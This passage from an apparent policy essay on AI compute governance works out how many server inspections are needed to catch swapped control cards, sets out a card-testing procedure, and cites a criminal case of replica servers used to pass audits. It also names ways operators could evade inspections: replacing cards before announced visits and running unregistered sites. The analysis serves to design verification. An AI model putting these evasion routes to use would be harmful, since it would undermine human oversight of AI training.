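If *d* is zero, because the substitute looks right and the inspector only looks, even 10,000 inspections will find nothing.

Swapped cards may be present even if inspections find none. If 300 perfect inspections find nothing, the authority can be fairly confident that fewer than about 100 cards have been swapped. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 swapped cards, it would have to inspect about 2,590 servers.

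Ten may not be worth that effort. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA plans for a number of defective items large enough to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI training, since a run of a given size needs a minimum number of chips to finish on time. Suppose a rule forbids unreported runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Finishing in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would take

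10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7.8 million) ≈ 1,290 GPUs,

or about 322 servers. If all of them needed uncontrolled cards, 92 perfect inspections would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. An operator willing to wait a year could use about a quarter as many servers, so the authority would need a larger sample.

Inspectors should wait until they arrive to choose which servers to check. If the operator knew the inspection date, a dozen technicians could put 100 original cards back in about a day, at an hour per card.

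The sample also covers only the servers that the operator has declared, so the calculations above don't cover an unregistered building full of AI servers. Avenhaus and Canty write that inspectors usually check a random sample of what the other party has reported. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on this kind of inspection contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

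### What the inspector has to test

Inspectors can learn little from a server's appearance, as a recent US criminal case shows. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) describes an alleged scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to pass an audit by the server maker, and reused some for a US government inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded them using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant has since pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro, denies the charges. The company is not a defendant.

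An uncontrolled card would be much harder to spot than those replicas, because it would work. It could be the same model as the original, with a copied label. Avellar and Grunewald recommend screening chips by serial number, then confirming a chip's identity by having it answer a cryptographic challenge while powered on. An inspector could check a control card as follows.

1. Shut down the server, remove the card and plug it into the inspector's own test board, with no connection to the operator's network. Ask it to sign a random number and its firmware hashes, and compare the results with the registry.
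2. Search the server for a second controller, extra cables and new solder, especially around the card's connector.
3. Put the card back, start the server and check that this card turns it on.
4. Challenge the AI chips directly and confirm that they belong to the same registered set.

The test board prevents the card from getting its answers from another card over the operator's network. The search and restart address the case where the card is genuine but doesn't control the server. The inspector could still miss a well-hidden modification inside the host board, and O'Gara and colleagues note that there is a limit to how thorough inspections can be. At an hour per server, 300 inspections would take four people about two weeks. The inspections would also take servers out of use, so the operator might reasonably ask for compensation.

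### When finding out later is enough

Reports, seals, cameras and inspections can reveal a swap, but none of them stops the server from running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) makes the same distinction for chips, between *tamper evidence* and *tamper responsiveness* (such as the self-disabling enclosure described earlier). It says there is limited evidence that either works well in practice.

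Ansari argues that governance hardware does not need to be tamper-proof, as long as evasion costs a company more than compliance and a government that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that others can find. The second condition is hard to meet with replaceable cards, because a technician can swap one with a screwdriver and leave no damage. Evidence of a swap would have to come from the registry, the seals and the missing reports.

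Detection after the fact can be enough to deter an operator with a lot to lose. A cloud company that wants to buy next year's chips, keep its licenses and avoid prosecution may not risk a 26 percent chance of being caught, let alone a 95 percent chance. The penalty has to be credible, and someone has to investigate whenever there are signs of a violation.

An annual inspection could come months after a 90-day training run had finished, so spreading the inspections over the year would help. In the example with 322 swapped servers, 75 perfect inspections over the 90 days would have about a 70 percent chance of finding a swap by the halfway point and about a 91 percent chance before the run ended.

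Detection is much weaker against a government that is ready to leave a treaty openly, or against an operator whose smuggled chips were never in the registry. It also fails if the forbidden job takes only a few days, because the operator can copy the finished model elsewhere before anyone arrives. In those cases, the AI chips themselves would have to be designed not to run without permission.
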